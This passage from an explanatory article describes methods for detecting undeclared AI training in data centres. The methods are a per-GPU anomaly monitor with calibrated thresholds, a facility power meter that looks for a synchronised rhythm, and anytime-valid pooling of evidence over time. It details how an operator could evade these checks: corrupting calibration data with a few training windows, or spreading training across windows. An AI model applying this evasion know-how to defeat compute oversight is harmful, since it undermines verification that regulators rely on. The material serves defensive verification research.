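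A small α makes the reference easier to corrupt. At an α of 1%, four windows of training in the calibration data were enough to corrupt it. If the threshold is meant to give one false flag in 1.7 billion windows, a single window of training anywhere in that data could raise the threshold too far.

Training can also get into the recordings the forest uses to learn what declared work looks like. When training made up 7% of these recordings, the check flagged none of the windows in another training run of the same kind.

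A silent failure doesn't require cheating. In one of Kimpson's tests, the forest was trained only on text generation, but the calibration windows included idle time. The forest gave idle windows high scores because they differed from its training data, and this raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on honest work.

The inspector can expose such failures with a positive control, which means giving the monitor known training work and checking that it raises an alarm. The working check flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. But after the 18 windows had corrupted the calibration data, the check still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed the hidden run completely. A positive control is therefore only reliable if it resembles declared work as closely as the hidden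 work would. This means the inspector still needs examples of forbidden work, though only to test the monitor.

The inspector also needs to witness the recording and make sure that no training happens during it. Kimpson compares this to establishing that a reference warhead is genuine.

### A power meter for the whole data centre

The cable supplying a data centre carries the combined power of all its chips. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. When the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls in step, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, whereas independent fluctuations would add up to only about 100 times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether an inspector could detect this rhythm with one meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). Their power traces were simulated,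 unlike the H200 measurements. They based the simulated training on published figures for real data centres, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and did not check it against measured traces.

The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or warm up, so a test for one fixed frequency can lose it. They therefore split five minutes of data into 36 overlapping frames and looked for the best slowly changing path through the frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The path's score is

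*V* = (Σ *L*ⱼ − Σ *d*ⱼ)/36.

Here *L*ⱼ is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the path's frequency in frame *j*, divided by its median strength over the whole band. The penalty *d*ⱼ is the number of steps of 0.0625 cycles a second that the path moves between frames. Training whose rhythm drifts still gets a high score because the path can follow it with a small penalty, whereas inference has no steady rhythm to follow.

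The threshold was the 99% quantile of *V* in simulated data centres without a large training run, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

Because the data were simulated, Kimpson and colleagues could also estimate how well the best possible test would do. They calculated an approximate likelihood ratio from the average frequency spectra of training and inference, averaging over 61 possible rhythms because the inspector wouldn't know the true one. This test detected every run, so the practical test was within 0.04 of the Neyman–Pearson optimum. A real inspector couldn't use the likelihood ratio without knowing both spectra exactly. The small gap shows that the practical test uses most of the information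 in the simulated signal, but real data centres may not produce such clear signals.

The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, most of the rhythm cancels out and detection falls to about a third. Equipment between the chips and the meter can also filter out the rhythm, and the inspector would then need a meter closer to the chips.

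### Pooling a day of evidence

A false-alarm rate of 1% for every five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at a single data centre. Training runs last much longer than five minutes, however, so the inspector can wait for more evidence. Kimpson and colleagues used an anytime-valid test. For each window they calculated a *p*-value, which is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows with a score at least as high. They converted this into

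*e* = 1/(2√*p*),

multiplied the values of *e* from successive windows, and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. For an honest operator, *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the average of *e* equal to 1. If the windows are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated honest days there were three false alarms, which is consistent with this limit.

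The highest possible value of *e* is about 35, which occurs when a window scores above all 5,000 honest ones. Two such windows in a row are enough for an alarm. An honest window usually reduces the product. For example, a *p* of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of its previous value.

The strongest concealment tested hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. The pooled test still caught 44% of the runs concealed this way within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer observation would not help with most of the other 13%. An ordinary-looking window lowers the logarithm of the product by about 0.19 on average, and the most suspicious possible window raises it by 3.6. The evidence therefore grows only if at least one window in 20 is that suspicious, and some of the concealed runs had fewer such windows.

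In real training of a 30-million-parameter model on one A100, concealment required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after the operator adjusted the training settings to suit it. If this were also true of large models, the operator would have to hide nearly twice as many chip-hours from any check on the total. But the model tested was small, and a better method of concealment may exist.

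The same way of pooling evidence over time could reduce false alarms in a fleet of 100,000 separately monitored GPUs. To keep the overall probability of a false alarm at 0.1%, each GPU's product would have to reach 100 million instead of 1,000. That takes only 2.7 times as much evidence, because evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. With 340 calibration windows, *e* can be at most √341/2, or 9.2, so nine windows (45 seconds of training) would be enough if they all scored above the calibration data. But an honest disturbance lasting 45 seconds would also set off the alarm, because its windows would not be independent. The inspector would have to space the windows further apart or learn how long such disturbances last.

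### What sets off the alarm

The facility test detects a rhythm, which work other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. They gave three classifiers eight features of each trace or a description of its waveform, and all three labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. The false-alarm rate of 1% applies only to honest work that resembles the simulated inference. A real inspector would have to set the threshold from the data centre's own recordings, and would again need to know that those recordings contained no forbidden training.

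A data centre may also be allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, and the test would detect that work too. The inspector could ask the operator to declare when such jobs run, but couldn't tell from the rhythm alone how large they are.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, as an anomaly is in nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues propose combining several layers of verification, so the inspector could follow up an alarm by re-running the declared work from the suspicious period, using the network records described by Cankaya and colleagues. An inspector could do this for a few alarms a year from one facility meter, but not for 11,000 an hour from individual GPUs.
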